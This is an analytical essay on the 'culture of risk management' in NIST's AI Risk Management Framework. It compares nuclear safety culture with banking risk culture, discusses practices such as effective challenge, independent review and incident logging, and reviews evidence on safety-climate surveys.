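# The "culture of risk management" in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

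## What GOVERN 4 asks for and where its ideas come from

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, to produce a guide to managing the risks of AI. NIST released the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on 26 January 2023. It intends the framework for voluntary use by any organization, in any sector, that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI systems. The framework's Core divides risk management into four functions. MAP means working out what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could affect. MEASURE means testing for the risks identified in MAP and tracking them. MANAGE means responding to those risks. GOVERN covers policies, responsibilities and people, and applies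 across the other three functions. Each function has categories, which are divided into subcategories. Each subcategory is a single sentence describing a condition the organization should meet. GOVERN has six categories and nineteen subcategories.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) contains two easily confused phrases about culture. The broader one describes the whole GOVERN function. It is the first item in section 5.1's list of what GOVERN does, which says that the function "cultivates and implements a culture of risk management". Everything in GOVERN counts toward that culture, from keeping an inventory of AI systems (1.6) to having a fallback when a supplier's system fails (6.2). The other phrase, "critical thinking and safety-first mindset", belongs to one subcategory, GOVERN 4.1.

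NIST gives two accounts of how culture relates to an organization's structures, processes and teams. In section 5.1, culture is a result, and an organization that has put the other three in place "should benefit from a purpose-driven culture". But in the framework's opening chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), NIST lists culture among the things an organization needs "for risk management to be effective", and warns that using the AI RMF will not by itself bring them about. Both accounts can be true, since habits and procedures reinforce each other. The order still matters to anyone assessing an organization, because a well-designed structure is some evidence of culture only if structures produce culture.

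### The three subcategories

GOVERN 4 as a whole is about people: "Organizational teams are committed to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk." Its subcategories are noticeably less ambitious and mostly concern policies and practices.

Under 4.1, an organization has policies and practices in place to foster a critical, safety-first mindset from design through use and so minimize potential negative impacts. On a strict reading, a company could meet this even if its engineers ignored its policy on speaking up, because the policy would still be "in place". GOVERN 1, by contrast, asks for policies that are "implemented effectively". NIST defines risk, risk management, risk tolerance and residual risk in the opening chapter, but doesn't define culture, mindset or "safety-first" there or in GOVERN.

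That last omission causes the most trouble, because readers have to decide for themselves what safety comes before. It might be revenue, a launch date, or the other qualities that NIST wants in an AI system. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists "safe" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with security, privacy, fairness and others, and NIST accepts elsewhere in the Core that these can conflict. For example, a filter that reads private messages to catch threats of violence improves safety but reduces privacy. NIST leaves such tradeoffs to management and asks only that measurement inform them. Its Playbook, an online companion of suggested actions, gives 4.1 somewhat more substance. For instance, it suggests policies that promote "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who can get a decision changed.

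Only 4.2 describes something the teams themselves do. They record the risks and potential impacts of any AI technology they build, assess or run, and they "communicate about the impacts more broadly". It doesn't specify the audience, which could be another team, the board, the customers or the public. The second half of the sentence also mentions only impacts, not risks. Since NIST defines risk as likelihood combined with the size of the consequences, a team could, on a literal reading, tell outsiders what its system might do to them without telling them how likely that is.

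GOVERN 4.3 covers practices "to enable AI testing, identification of incidents, and information sharing". These practices make testing possible, while the expectation that organizations test their systems before deployment and regularly afterwards comes under MEASURE. NIST does not say who should receive the shared information, and GOVERN does not define an incident, so each organization decides whether to log a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not).

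NIST has since returned to this subject in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants. In the bulletin, incidents include cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies have used in place of AI since an executive order of 29 September 2026. As Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves the statutory definition of AI unchanged. NIST still lists incident information sharing and the split of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work, so an organization trying to carry out 4.3 fully has incomplete guidance.

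NIST lets organizations choose among the Core's categories and subcategories according to their needs and resources, and writes that the Core's actions "do not constitute a checklist". Organizations may likewise use as many or as few of the Playbook's suggestions as suit them. Because the framework sets no pass mark, a company can truthfully say it uses the AI RMF without having done anything about GOVERN 4. Even working through 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 line by line would not show that a company's teams have the commitment the category asks for.

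The loose wording makes sense because the same text has to serve a hospital buying a diagnostic tool, a ten-person start-up and a company training the most powerful models in the world, and a fixed list would suit one of them at most. But it also leaves readers to decide what "safety-first" means, and those from safety engineering will tend to interpret it differently from those from banking.

### Safety culture, from the reactor

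NIST cites neither tradition in the wording of GOVERN 4, so the evidence of descent lies in the vocabulary. The nuclear side is older. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979, investigators for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that the principal deficiencies in reactor safety were "management problems" and not hardware problems. The word "culture" arrived after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. J. N. Sorensen told the story in a 2002 survey written for one of the commission's advisory committees, the NRC's *Safety Culture*. (The underlying thought goes back further still. Sorensen's survey mentions Heinrich's "domino theory" of the 1930s, in which a social environment conducive to accidents is the first domino to fall.)

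The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) reviewed the Chernobyl accident and traced its root cause to "the so-called human element". It called for better training, audits to counter the complacency that comes with routine, and constant awareness among all staff of what could happen if they departed from procedure. INSAG said formal procedures needed a supplement, which it called a "nuclear safety culture".

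Two years later, in 1988, INSAG made safety culture one of its basic principles for nuclear plants. It described staff with an "inherently questioning attitude" who pass on safety information freely, and managers who encourage them to admit their errors. NIST's "critical thinking" resembles that attitude, but the wording of GOVERN 4 includes nothing like the encouragement to admit errors. Sorensen had reservations about the 1988 version because most of what INSAG listed was good practice that people had recommended before anyone spoke of safety culture. The one addition was the claim that good practices matter partly for the "environment of safety consciousness" they create, which Sorensen found plausible but in need of testing.

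INSAG-4, a 1991 report, gave a proper definition of safety culture as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which establishes that nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The two quoted phrases are in slight tension. An overriding priority comes before everything else, whereas attention warranted by significance comes in degrees, and a loose handrail warrants less of it than a cracked pipe. INSAG was therefore not demanding zero risk. The natural reading is that the seriousness of a safety problem, rather than the plant's production schedule, should determine how much attention it gets.

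INSAG-4 also states more frankly than the AI RMF that sound procedures are not enough if staff merely go through the motions. It concedes that attitudes are generally intangible, and argues that a main task is therefore to find ways of using their tangible signs to test what lies underneath. A policy is enough to satisfy 4.1 but not INSAG-4.

### Risk culture, from the bank

Banking developed its own version of this idea after the 2008 financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published guidance on risk culture for bank supervisors in April 2014. In its announcement, the FSB called weaknesses in risk culture "a root cause of the global financial crisis" because they led to compliance failures. Supervisors had long judged a bank's culture informally. Julie Dickson, the Canadian supervisor who chaired the FSB group on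 supervisory effectiveness, said the guidance would help them explain their view of a bank's culture and intervene before bad habits became established.

The FSB defines risk culture as an institution's norms, attitudes and behaviors related to risk awareness, risk taking and risk management. It considers a risk culture sound when it promotes sound risk-taking and when people recognize, assess, escalate and promptly address emerging risks and any activity that exceeds the bank's risk appetite (the amount of risk it has chosen to accept). The FSB chose not to set a "target" culture for banks to copy, but gave supervisors some foundational elements to look for.

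This is a thin explanation of the crisis. The FSB's announcement doesn't compare banks with strong and weak cultures, and culture is easy to blame once the damage is visible. INSAG's verdict on Chernobyl has the same weakness. Both bodies started from a catastrophe and inferred the attitudes that preceded it, and their verdicts don't show how many organizations with similar attitudes came through unharmed.

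INSAG and the FSB both start with senior management, as does NIST, and both need bad news to reach it. But safety culture and risk culture have different aims. A bank makes money by taking risks, because it cannot lend without the chance that borrowers won't repay. Its board chooses how much risk to take, and a sound risk culture keeps the bank's conduct within that choice, so even a bank that takes large risks can have an excellent risk culture. A nuclear power station makes money by selling electricity and gains nothing from the risk of a radiation leak. Its safety culture is meant to put safety before production when the two conflict.

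### Which of the two is "safety-first"?

Suppose that a week before launch, testers at a software company discover that its medical chatbot sometimes recommends a wrong dose, and they can't yet tell how often. In a good bank-style culture, they report the problem at once, someone estimates the risk, and the company goes ahead with the launch if the estimate is below the limit it has set. In a good reactor-style culture, not knowing how often the error occurs is itself a reason to wait. Both cultures consider and communicate the risk, as GOVERN 4 requires, but only the reactor-style culture puts safety first in the ordinary sense.

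The phrase comes from the nuclear industry, but most of the framework around it comes from banking. NIST states that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organization's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. Where no law or sector guideline sets a tolerance, organizations "should define reasonable risk tolerance". NIST says that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the effort wastes scarce resources. In NIST's account, a risk management culture helps an organization recognize that not all AI risks are alike and allocate resources accordingly.

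NIST sets one real limit on the organization's discretion. When a system presents unacceptable levels of negative risk, the organization should stop developing and deploying it "in a safe manner" until it has the risks sufficiently under control. NIST's examples are significant harm that is imminent, severe harm already under way, and the presence of catastrophic risks. In these cases safety comes before production, whatever the business case. But NIST gives no thresholds for "severe" or "catastrophic", and because the framework is voluntary, the organization itself decides whether a system's risks have reached that level. For lower risks, its own tolerance applies. Even under MEASURE 2.6, the subcategory on safety testing, the organization demonstrates both that the system is safe and that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance".

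One can reconcile the texts by reading "safety-first" to mean that teams ask what could go wrong before they ask what the product will earn. The organization then uses its risk tolerance to decide what to do about the answer. This is probably the best reading available, and it fits both the word "mindset" and, fairly closely, INSAG's "attention warranted by their significance". But it also accepts most of the bank's position, because a company with a very high tolerance for risk could adopt the mindset sincerely, follow GOVERN 4 fully and still release a system that a more cautious company would hold back.

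The banking model also fits AI badly in one respect, because an AI developer that sets its own risk tolerance is largely setting it for other people. "Readiness to bear the risk" makes sense when the party choosing the risk is the one that stands to lose. A bank's shareholders are the first to lose, though the crisis showed how far the losses can spread beyond them. NIST counts harms to individuals, communities, society and the planet as AI risks, and says that residual risk, the risk left after all precautions, "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities". In this way an AI developer resembles the operator of a nuclear reactor, whose neighbors are also exposed to the risk. This is the best argument for giving "safety-first" its stronger, nuclear sense, even though NIST's text does not require it.

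### Where the text stands

NIST described the AI RMF from the start as a living document and promised a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028, but the revision has already begun. By mid-2026 NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* carried a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised", and NIST has said that it will update the Playbook afterwards. No revised draft was public by early December 2026. Under NIST's numbering rules, a minor revision would become version 1.1 and a major one would change the first digit. NIST has also added to the framework through profiles, which adapt it to a particular technology or setting. It released one for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026.

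Part of the revision comes from the White House, which told NIST in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. GOVERN 4 mentions none of these, so its wording could stay the same, but GOVERN 3 is more likely to change. It gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", and under 3.1 a diverse team informs decisions about risk, with diversity covering disciplines, experience and expertise as well as demographics. NIST explains that diverse teams share ideas and assumptions more openly and so bring problems to the surface. That is an argument about critical thinking, the subject of 4.1. If NIST deletes GOVERN 3.1 instead of rewording it around disciplines and expertise, the framework loses one of its few concrete suggestions about what might produce critical thinking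 in a team.

A draft revision of another NIST document, Special Publication 800-221, hints at how the agency now thinks about risk culture. Published on 22 October 2026, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) is meant to help organizations include technology risks in the risk management of the whole enterprise. It covers super intelligence, cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains, among other areas. In the accompanying bulletin, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), NIST reports that it updated sections to better reflect "risk culture, risk capacity, and comprehensive risk assessment" as aspects of enterprise risk management. Risk capacity, the amount of risk an organization could absorb, is a term bankers would recognize. They would also recognize the draft's stated aim of expressing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational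 terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks and divide resources among them. Harm to outsiders would presumably enter that comparison through its effect on the enterprise. The draft does not amend the AI RMF, and NIST is taking comments on it until 7 December 2026.

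## Putting a culture of risk management into practice

NIST's Playbook lists fourteen suggested actions for GOVERN 4, eleven of which begin with "Establish". The organization usually establishes a policy, so, as with 4.1 itself, paperwork would be enough for most of the list. Compliance tools make it more tempting to settle for paperwork. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2025) links NIST's guidance on generative AI to a general catalogue of controls. It pairs NIST's condition that legal requirements "are understood, managed, and documented" with a control that begins "Mechanisms exist to facilitate". The mapping presents the two as overlapping, not equivalent, but a company working from the catalogue will look for a mechanism, and it can have one even if nobody there understands the law.

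The actions are easier to understand as attempts to change what people do at particular points in a product's life, starting with its design.

### Oversight staff at the design stage

NIST suggests a policy that brings in legal, compliance and risk management staff "from the outset of the system design process". The main reason is that problems take less work to fix early. Suppose a lender wants a model to rank loan applicants, and a lawyer notices that one input, ZIP code, closely tracks race. In the first week, the team can drop the input in an afternoon. A week before launch, it would have to retrain and retest the model, and the lawyer would feel some pressure to decide that the input is acceptable.

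Companies can choose how closely to involve these staff. A lawyer can sit in on design meetings, review a short questionnaire or approve the design before work starts. Few companies have enough lawyers for every meeting. Elsewhere in the Playbook, NIST suggests giving each system a risk level that combines the estimated size and likelihood of its impacts. A company could reserve the closest involvement for systems with the highest levels. However, someone has to assign the level before much is known about the system, and that person is often on the team that wants fewer meetings and so has a reason to choose a low level.

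NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024 extends oversight across a system's whole life, from formulating the problem and choosing suppliers to retiring the system. The choice of supplier matters because a company that builds on another developer's model makes its biggest design decision when it picks that model.

Inviting risk staff to meetings no longer serves its purpose if the team has already settled the design. Attendance lists look the same either way, so it is more useful to know when the risk staff first commented and whether the team could still easily change anything at that point.

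### Effective challenge and its three conditions

NIST recommends effective challenge partly as a remedy for groupthink. The term comes from banking. NIST's references for GOVERN 4.1 include *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. Banks use mathematical models to price loans and estimate losses, and the regulators wanted people other than a model's builders to look for its errors and get them fixed.

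On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced that letter with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept effective challenge and said that challengers need the expertise to criticize the model, enough independence to stay objective, and "organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

Three people might review the medical chatbot that sometimes recommends a wrong dose, and each lacks something a reviewer needs. A marketing director from another division is independent and senior, but may not see that fifty test questions are too few. If the chatbot gets one answer in a hundred wrong, a test of that size will miss the problem about 60% of the time. The engineer who built the dosing feature would see this at once, but has spent six months on the feature and wants it released. An outside pharmacist is knowledgeable and independent and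 may write an excellent memo, but the launch can go ahead anyway because nobody has to answer it. Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, often lack authority in the same way. NIST describes them as outside experts or staff independent of the builders, so they are independent and usually have the expertise. Management still has to decide whether their findings can delay a launch.

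The 2011 letter listed slightly different conditions: "incentives, competence, and influence". Independence doesn't guarantee good incentives, since a reviewer in a separate department still has a reason to approve a launch if their bonus depends on it. In SR 26-2, the regulators still mention misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a possible conflict of interest.

They also write that the quality of validation, the checks on whether a model performs as expected, depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". A separate validation department therefore doesn't prove that a bank's reviews are good, and a bank without one may still have good reviews. But effective challenge still requires independence, so this doesn't permit builders to approve their own work.

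In *Good Intentions — Bad Results*, bank lawyer Margaret Tahyar describes how the practice turned into paperwork. Examiners insisted that banks keep logs of effective challenge, and banks kept minutes of management meetings that were almost transcripts. Tahyar argues that this work distracted banks and supervisors from real dangers, such as the effect of rising interest rates in 2022. She advises the banks that paid for the paperwork and relies partly on anecdote, but her account is plausible, because people who know their challenges are being logged get credit for asking even easy questions. The 2011 letter has a better test. In it, the regulators judged validation partly by what a bank did about the problems its reviewers found. A company could record what each challenge changed and, where nothing changed, who decided that and why.

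### Generative AI and the bank regulators

The regulators left generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text) out of SR 26-2, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". An AI company that follows the Playbook's reference will therefore find a withdrawn letter whose replacement doesn't cover the products the company is most likely to be building. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin published with the new guidance, said the agencies planned to ask for public input on banks' use of these systems. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, predicted that examiners would keep asking banks how they challenge generative AI, with or without guidance.

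On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. The OCC tells them not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite for it. The strength of a bank's controls "could increase with the potential consequences" of an AI agent's failure or misuse, which matter more than the system's technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Uses with more serious consequences may call for tighter limits on what the system does alone, closer human oversight and more independent validation.

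The OCC's framework also includes "independent challenge", paired with internal audit as one of sixteen components. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the older model-risk principles "may be instructive" for these systems, but that a bank may adapt the amount of independence to the consequences, how fast the system changes and its reliance on outside models. The law firm notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards. The OCC doesn't supervise AI developers, but they could borrow its ranking by consequences to decide which products most need independent challenge.

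### Three lines of defense

Large banks try to get effective challenge by dividing risk work among separate groups. The OCC's (2023) standards for these banks assign separate roles to front line units, independent risk management and internal audit. Front line units take risks in the course of business, risk managers oversee those units, and auditors check both groups. In an AI company, the equivalents would be the product team, a risk or safety team, and an audit team. NIST names this arrangement, the three lines of defense, as one way to get effective challenge.

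A product team that has promised a launch date will tend to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably, even if its members are honest, and they may not notice the bias. This is the best argument for independent review, because reviewers with no launch date of their own are more likely to judge the result accurately. Reviewers can also become too lenient, particularly if they depend on the product team for information, so the auditors check whether they still raise objections.

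When the FSB consulted on its risk culture guidance in November 2013, the British academics Ashby, Power and Palermo warned against treating the three lines model as a rigid standard. In *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture*, which drew on interviews at banks and insurers, they reported that the more independent a risk function is, the less its staff tend to take part in business decisions. The staff then lose influence early on, when a decision is easiest to change, and business managers may come to distrust them. Many risk managers said the business became more open as they worked more closely with it. These findings are a problem for the Playbook, because NIST wants risk staff involved from the start and also offers three lines as a way to challenge what gets built.

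Ashby and colleagues found that safety staff in the airline industry work very closely with pilots and engineers, and that all of them feel responsible for keeping aircraft safe. The usual argument against working this closely is that risk staff will "go native" and stop objecting. Ashby and colleagues answer that this assumes a different attitude, in which people put their own interests, or their group's, before the organization's.

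An airline is a poor guide to an AI company because a pilot who ignores a safety warning is on the plane, while a product manager who ignores one about a medical chatbot is rarely one of its patients. Capture doesn't require selfishness, either. A risk specialist who helped design a safeguard will have more trouble than an outsider seeing that it doesn't work. The academics have a stronger example in HBOS, a British bank that got into trouble despite strong central control.

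Early involvement and independent review are both valuable, and a company can have both by giving the two jobs to different people. One risk specialist works with the product team from the first week. Another, who had no part in the design, reviews the result before launch and can delay it. The regulators allowed something similar in 2011, when they accepted that developers and users might do some validation work best, provided an independent party reviewed it critically. This arrangement duplicates some effort, and the reviewer has to learn the system from scratch.

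A small firm may not have two such people. NIST acknowledges that three lines "may be impractical for smaller organizations" and suggests building a strong risk culture by other means, such as effective challenge. Even some AI developers lacked an internal audit function when the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, commented on a draft of the Generative AI Profile. GovAI's *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* recommended sorting NIST's suggested actions by an organization's maturity.

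A small firm can have engineers on one product review another product, name a director to hear unresolved disagreements, and pay an outside specialist to examine the few launches that could do the most damage. These reviewers still won't be fully independent. In 2011 the regulators wanted validators with no stake in the outcome, but at a start-up where every employee holds shares, every internal reviewer has a stake. The outside specialist has less at stake but still hopes to be hired again.

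### Rewarding and protecting people who object

NIST suggests policies that "incentivize safety-first mindset and general critical thinking". These policies address the problem that everyone can see the cost when an engineer delays a launch, but nobody sees an accident that the delay prevents. A company can count review work toward promotion, pay bonuses for it, or have senior managers publicly thank the person who held up a product.

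Ashby and colleagues found that incentives can change behavior but may do little for goals more than about five years away. Some of the mutual, or member-owned, institutions they studied relied more on loyalty and ethics. Paying people for each objection would probably produce too many objections. It seems safer to treat good reviewing as part of the job and make sure that nobody suffers for an honest objection that turns out to be wrong. Ashby and colleagues describe a related idea, a "just" culture, in which people answer for their own actions but aren't blamed for innocent mistakes. An annual appraisal can include a line about speaking up, but the commitment exists only on paper if every manager ticks that line for every employee.

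Whistleblower protection is for cases where ordinary reporting channels have failed. NIST suggests it for insiders who report "perceived serious problems with AI systems". The word "perceived" is important because, if protection depended on being right, employees would have to investigate the problem themselves before reporting it. The company must decide who receives reports (a manager, a board member or someone outside), whether people can report anonymously and whether contractors count as insiders. Anonymity is difficult in a small firm, where perhaps only three people knew about the problem. A policy can be worthless if staff have signed confidentiality agreements that appear to forbid using it. Management can learn very little from an unused hotline, because staff may have no concerns or may not trust it.

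### Deciding whether to launch

Under GOVERN 4.2, NIST recommends impact assessments, which describe whom a system could affect and how. An assessment can inform a "go/no-go" decision, but only if the team writes it while not proceeding is still an option. NIST advises starting assessments early and repeating them as goals and outcomes change.

The product team knows the system best and has the most to gain from a reassuring assessment, so NIST suggests considering conflicts of interest and undue influence. It also suggests including the views of operators, users and communities the system might affect. For generative AI, the Profile also covers impacts further downstream, such as those of third-party plugins, and recommends that organizations establish terms of use, which restrict how customers use a system but do much less to protect them from it.

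An assessment has become paperwork when most of it is copied from the last one and no result could have stopped the launch. One remedy is to decide which results would stop the launch before the test results arrive. The chatbot company might decide not to launch unless it is 95% confident that wrong doses occur in fewer than one answer in 10,000. Its testers would then need to check about 30,000 answers to questions typical of real use and find no wrong doses. The company should find out whether it can afford a test of that size before it announces a launch date.

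### Recording what went wrong, and what nearly did

For GOVERN 4.3, NIST suggests testing products in-house before release, keeping records of incidents, and setting rules for disclosing them. The Profile adds the minimum details for an incident report on generative AI, including who reported the incident, when it happened, what happened and whom it affected. In the Playbook's documentation questions for GOVERN 4.1, NIST asks whether processes for reporting near misses are "documented and available", so an organization can answer yes even if nobody has ever used them.

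Near misses are worth investigating and sharing because they can expose the same weaknesses as accidents without the harm. During the SolarWinds hacking campaign, discovered in 2020, one company stopped an intrusion and traced it to its SolarWinds server. The company did not investigate deeply or share the near miss widely, so it may have missed a chance to expose the campaign earlier.

A company also has to decide whom to tell. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides from its May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. The Playbook mentions sharing with users, affected communities and public collections such as the AI Incident Database.

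Openness exposes companies to legal and commercial harm. Participants in a workshop on learning from cybersecurity incidents, supported by Harvard's Belfer Center, warned that companies are unlikely to cooperate fully under a voluntary regime, according to findings published on the Shostack + Friends Blog. They also recommended keeping fact finding separate from fault finding. A company can do that internally by having one person establish what happened and leaving any discipline to someone else. Incident logs tend to become unreliable when managers treat a falling count as success, because staff can lower the count by reporting less.

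### A worked example (invented)

A hypothetical company with 40 employees sells AI software to medical clinics. Over a year, its reviewers examine 24 AI launches. They require changes to six, stop one and let the other 17 go ahead as proposed. The company logs no near misses that year.

The 24 reviews, about two a month, show that reviewing is a habit, but not how many launches there were. If engineers released another ten AI features as "minor updates" without review, the reviewers saw only 24 of 34 launches, about 71%, and the missing ten may include features that someone didn't want to discuss.

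The six changes affected a quarter of what the reviewers saw, which is evidence against pure rubber-stamping. But a new sentence in a disclaimer counts the same as the removal of a feature that answered questions about medication. The product team may also have already planned some of the changes. If the figure falls to two the next year, engineers may have learned to anticipate the reviewers' objections, or the reviewers may have grown tired of making them.

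A launch stopped by a reviewer may be the best evidence of a culture of risk management, because it can show that the reviewer has standing in the company, the condition that is hardest to see from outside. It shows real influence if the sales team had a customer waiting, but proves little if the customer had already walked away, since the company then lost nothing by stopping the launch.

The absence of near misses is probably the most worrying result, though it looks like the best. If each launch had a one-in-ten chance of producing a near miss that someone noticed and logged, the chance of an empty log after 24 launches would be about 8%. At one in twenty, it would be 29%, so the zero alone doesn't prove that anyone is hiding near misses. But the reviewers found enough problems to change six products and stop a seventh, and they are unlikely to have caught every serious flaw before release.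 More likely, nobody has told the staff what counts as a near miss, or the form discourages reports by asking who was at fault. The company could check by reading a month of customer complaints and engineers' messages and counting the events that belonged in the log.

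## Whether surveys and inspections can measure a risk culture

Attitudes are intangible, as INSAG-4 conceded, so an assessor has to infer them from visible signs such as questionnaire answers or meeting minutes.

| Instrument | What the assessor observes | What the assessor infers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Answers to fixed questions on one date | How people behave at work, and whether colleagues share their views |
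| Interviews and observation | What people say and do with an outsider in the room | What they say and do when the outsider has gone |
| Document review | Policies, minutes, incident logs, pay rules | Whether anyone follows them |
| Text analysis of company reports | How often certain words appear | What the people at the company value |

An inspection usually combines interviews, observation and documents. But most of the statistical evidence comes from surveys, because a questionnaire reaches a whole workforce cheaply and produces a number. Researchers use these surveys to measure "safety climate", meaning employees' perceptions of the priority that safety gets, as a stand-in for safety culture.

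Employees may answer surveys too favorably if they suspect that managers can identify them, and people who have only worked in one place have little to compare it with. When assessors studied Norway's rail administration in 2010, the questionnaires and interviews gave different results. Rolfsen (2012), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, argued that questionnaires alone are insufficient. Rolfsen was a consultant, and consultants can bill more for interviews, but Cram (2015), in *A Paradigm Shift In Organisational Safety Culture Evaluation And Training*, reported that both academics and companies saw significant flaws in the existing questionnaires.

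### The Financial Stability Board's four indicators

Bank supervisors have to use such evidence to judge a particular bank. The FSB's 2014 guidance gave them four indicators, which Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014) lists as tone from the top, accountability, effective communication and challenge, and incentives.

The FSB's draft of November 2013 explains the indicators. Tone from the top means that directors and senior managers act on the values they announce. A supervisor might look at how quickly management fixes problems auditors raise. Accountability means that employees at every level understand the bank's approach to risk and know that they will answer for the risks they take. The third indicator, which the draft calls just "effective challenge", means that decision-makers hear a range of views and let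 people test current practices. Incentives are sound when pay and promotion reward the behavior the bank says it wants.

The FSB told supervisors to consider the four together and to look for the causes behind their ordinary findings. If examiners find that traders broke their limits three times, for example, they would ask why nobody stopped the traders after the first. Some authorities consulted or hired behavioral psychologists for this work. One supervisor quoted in Tapestry Networks' *Developing effective and sustainable risk cultures in banks* (2014) compared it to the supervision of decades ago, with its "emphasis on people, not a model-based approach". Such assessments are the opinions of experienced people. The best evidence on whether measurements of culture predict anything comes from outside banking.

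### Surveys at US nuclear plants

US nuclear plants are a good place to test a culture survey because they report their performance in detail to the NRC and to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Morrow, Koves and Barnes, who worked for those two organizations, tested one there in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (2014). In the summer of 2010, they had the survey sent to about 100 randomly chosen people at each site. About 48% responded, giving 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97% of the country's plants.

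The final questionnaire had 60 statements, such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", which workers rated from 1 to 7. Morrow and colleagues checked that people at the same site gave similar enough answers for a site average to be meaningful. They then compared each site's average with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

The table gives some of the correlations, which can run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. The negative numbers here mean that plants with better survey scores had fewer problems. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

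| Performance measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Inspection findings that inspectors tied to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Human error rate | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
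| Staff accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Six of the 11 measures correlated significantly with the overall score in 2010 and seven in 2011, but only three did in both years. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 22 comparisons, so it is unlikely to explain them all, even though several of the measures overlap. With 63 plants, the individual correlations are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval around −0.37 runs from about −0.57 to −0.13.

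The inspection findings are weak evidence, because an inspector who ties a fault to a wider weakness is already judging something close to culture. Shutdowns and impurities are better evidence. The 2010 figures also cover months before the survey, so workers who saw an emergency shutdown in March may have marked their plant down in June because of it. The 2011 figures avoid this problem, but Morrow and colleagues did not adjust them for a plant's earlier record, so the NRC may have learned little from the survey that it didn't already know.

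Plants whose staff reported more of a "questioning attitude", the survey's closest match to the "critical thinking" of GOVERN 4.1, had fewer allegations in the same year (−0.41) and the next (−0.48). This makes sense because employees who get answers inside the plant have less reason to go to the regulator. The items on personal responsibility were nearly useless because almost everyone agreed that raising safety concerns is their job, with an average answer of 6.54 out of 7. An AI company would probably learn as little from asking its engineers whether they personally care about safety.

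### Do good attitudes prevent injuries, or do injuries change attitudes?

Research on workplace injuries covers many more industries. In *Workplace Safety*, a meta-analysis by Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), individual workers' perceptions had an average correlation of only −0.14 with accidents and injuries. When researchers averaged perceptions across a group, the average correlation was −0.39, based on 13 studies and 421 groups. The group figure is the relevant one for judging an organization.

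Christian and colleagues found that groups' safety ratings correlated more strongly with injuries from medical or official records (−0.42) than with injuries that workers reported themselves (−0.21), though only two studies contributed to the second figure. If the link arose simply because gloomy workers complain about safety and also report more injuries, self-reported injuries should have shown the stronger correlation.

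Timing is a more serious problem. In many studies, researchers measured climate after the injuries had happened. A crew that sees a colleague hurt may well conclude that management doesn't care about safety, and its low score is then a result of the injury. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) examined the two directions separately. Group climate had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries, and injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with later climate. Beus and colleagues call the difference very small, and the most likely explanation is that climate and injuries affect each other. For anyone trying to anticipate problems, the relevant figure is −0.24, since past injuries are usually already on record.

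Beus and colleagues also estimated that the true correlation could lie anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18 depending on the setting, so in some workplaces a climate survey may predict nothing. The link was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, which suggests that a survey goes out of date. The most dependable predictor was how committed workers thought their managers were to safety, with a correlation of −0.30 and a range that stayed below zero. This gives some support for including tone from the top among the FSB's indicators. In four studies, better worker opinions of safety procedures went with slightly *more* later injuries (0.19). These results give no reason to accept good procedures as proof of a good culture, though four studies are too few to show that good procedures hurt people.

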